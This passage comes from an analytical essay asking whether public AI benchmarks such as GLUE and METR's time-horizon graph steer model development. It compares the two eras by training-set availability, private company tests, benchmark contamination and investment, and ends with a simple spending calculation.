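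The other consistent predictor was the number of test questions, partly because of how the index is calculated. Suppose the best system scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%. With 100 questions the index is 0.98, while with 10,000 it is about 0.82, because the same gap is clearer on a larger test. The finding has some bearing on how to build a useful benchmark, but none on whether a benchmark steers developers.

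Private test sets made no clear difference in the study, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them, which is too few to conclude that secrecy has no effect.

Newer tests show that rapid gains don't require a leaderboard like GLUE's. METR publishes no leaderboard and keeps many of its tasks private. In May 2026, 14 months after publishing its time-horizon graph, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Systems also took about 14 months to pass the human score on GLUE. Progress is slower on some harder tests. According to Understanding AI, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, was 13.4% at its release in early 2025, and Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%.

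### How the two periods differ

SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE came with training sets, so developers could use them to train models as well as to test them. METR supplies no comparable training set, and some newer tests could not have one. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* describes a mathematics benchmark made of real unsolved problems, which have no known answers to train on. Developers should get less help from training on a new benchmark of this kind than they did from training on SQuAD or GLUE.

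Companies can also build their own tests. Rein estimates that paying people to complete METR's main set of tasks cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Creating the tasks was harder and more expensive, but a large AI company could afford that too. If companies already have good internal tests, a public benchmark helps them choose methods less than it helped academic teams that relied on shared datasets. Outsiders can't easily check whether companies have such tests. RoBERTa reports the comparisons behind many of its design choices, but a company's private tests leave no such public record, and some may be copies of public ones.

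Changes in training support the opposite conclusion. When developers trained a separate copy of BERT for each task, they could fairly easily tell which gains came from pretraining and which from a benchmark's own examples. A developer can now train one general model on many kinds of tasks before releasing it, so its scores may rise together partly because it was trained for several tests at once. T5's developers tried something similar by mixing labelled tasks into pretraining, though this barely changed the model's SuperGLUE scores.

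Akhtar and colleagues cite a warning from OpenAI that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark's source material a model saw in training. A broad rise in scores is therefore weaker evidence today than it was in 2018 against the view that benchmarks steer model development. If companies choose training tasks based on public benchmarks, the benchmarks could have more influence than GLUE did. But companies that choose tasks based on customer demand may produce almost the same scores, so it is hard to tell from outside how a company chose its tasks.

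The purpose of publication has changed too. GLUE's creators wanted to encourage better general language systems and designed the scoring to reward them. METR wants to know how close AI is to speeding up its own development. METR's researchers chose not to colour the graph by company, partly to avoid encouraging a race. Such choices should weaken the effect of competition, though other people can still rank the models.

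The comparison is limited most by differences in money. Google pretrained BERT-Large in four days, and universities could fine-tune it cheaply. Rein now thinks of the time-horizon trend as something like an economic model, in which competing companies put in ever more money and computing power. Attention and investment may therefore matter more than they did in 2018, and the earlier record provides the least evidence about how benchmarks steer them.

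A simple calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose that spending on AI triples every year, that capabilities depend only on the current level of spending, and that the graph permanently raises spending by a fraction x. It then brings every later capability forward by

ln(1 + x) / ln 3 years

A 1% increase in spending saves about three days, and a 10% increase about a month. These assumptions are much too simple, since capabilities also depend on research and past investment, but they turn a vague claim about hype into a question about the size of x. Quotations from investors can't answer that question, because companies compete with one another and have customers to serve whether or not METR publishes a graph.
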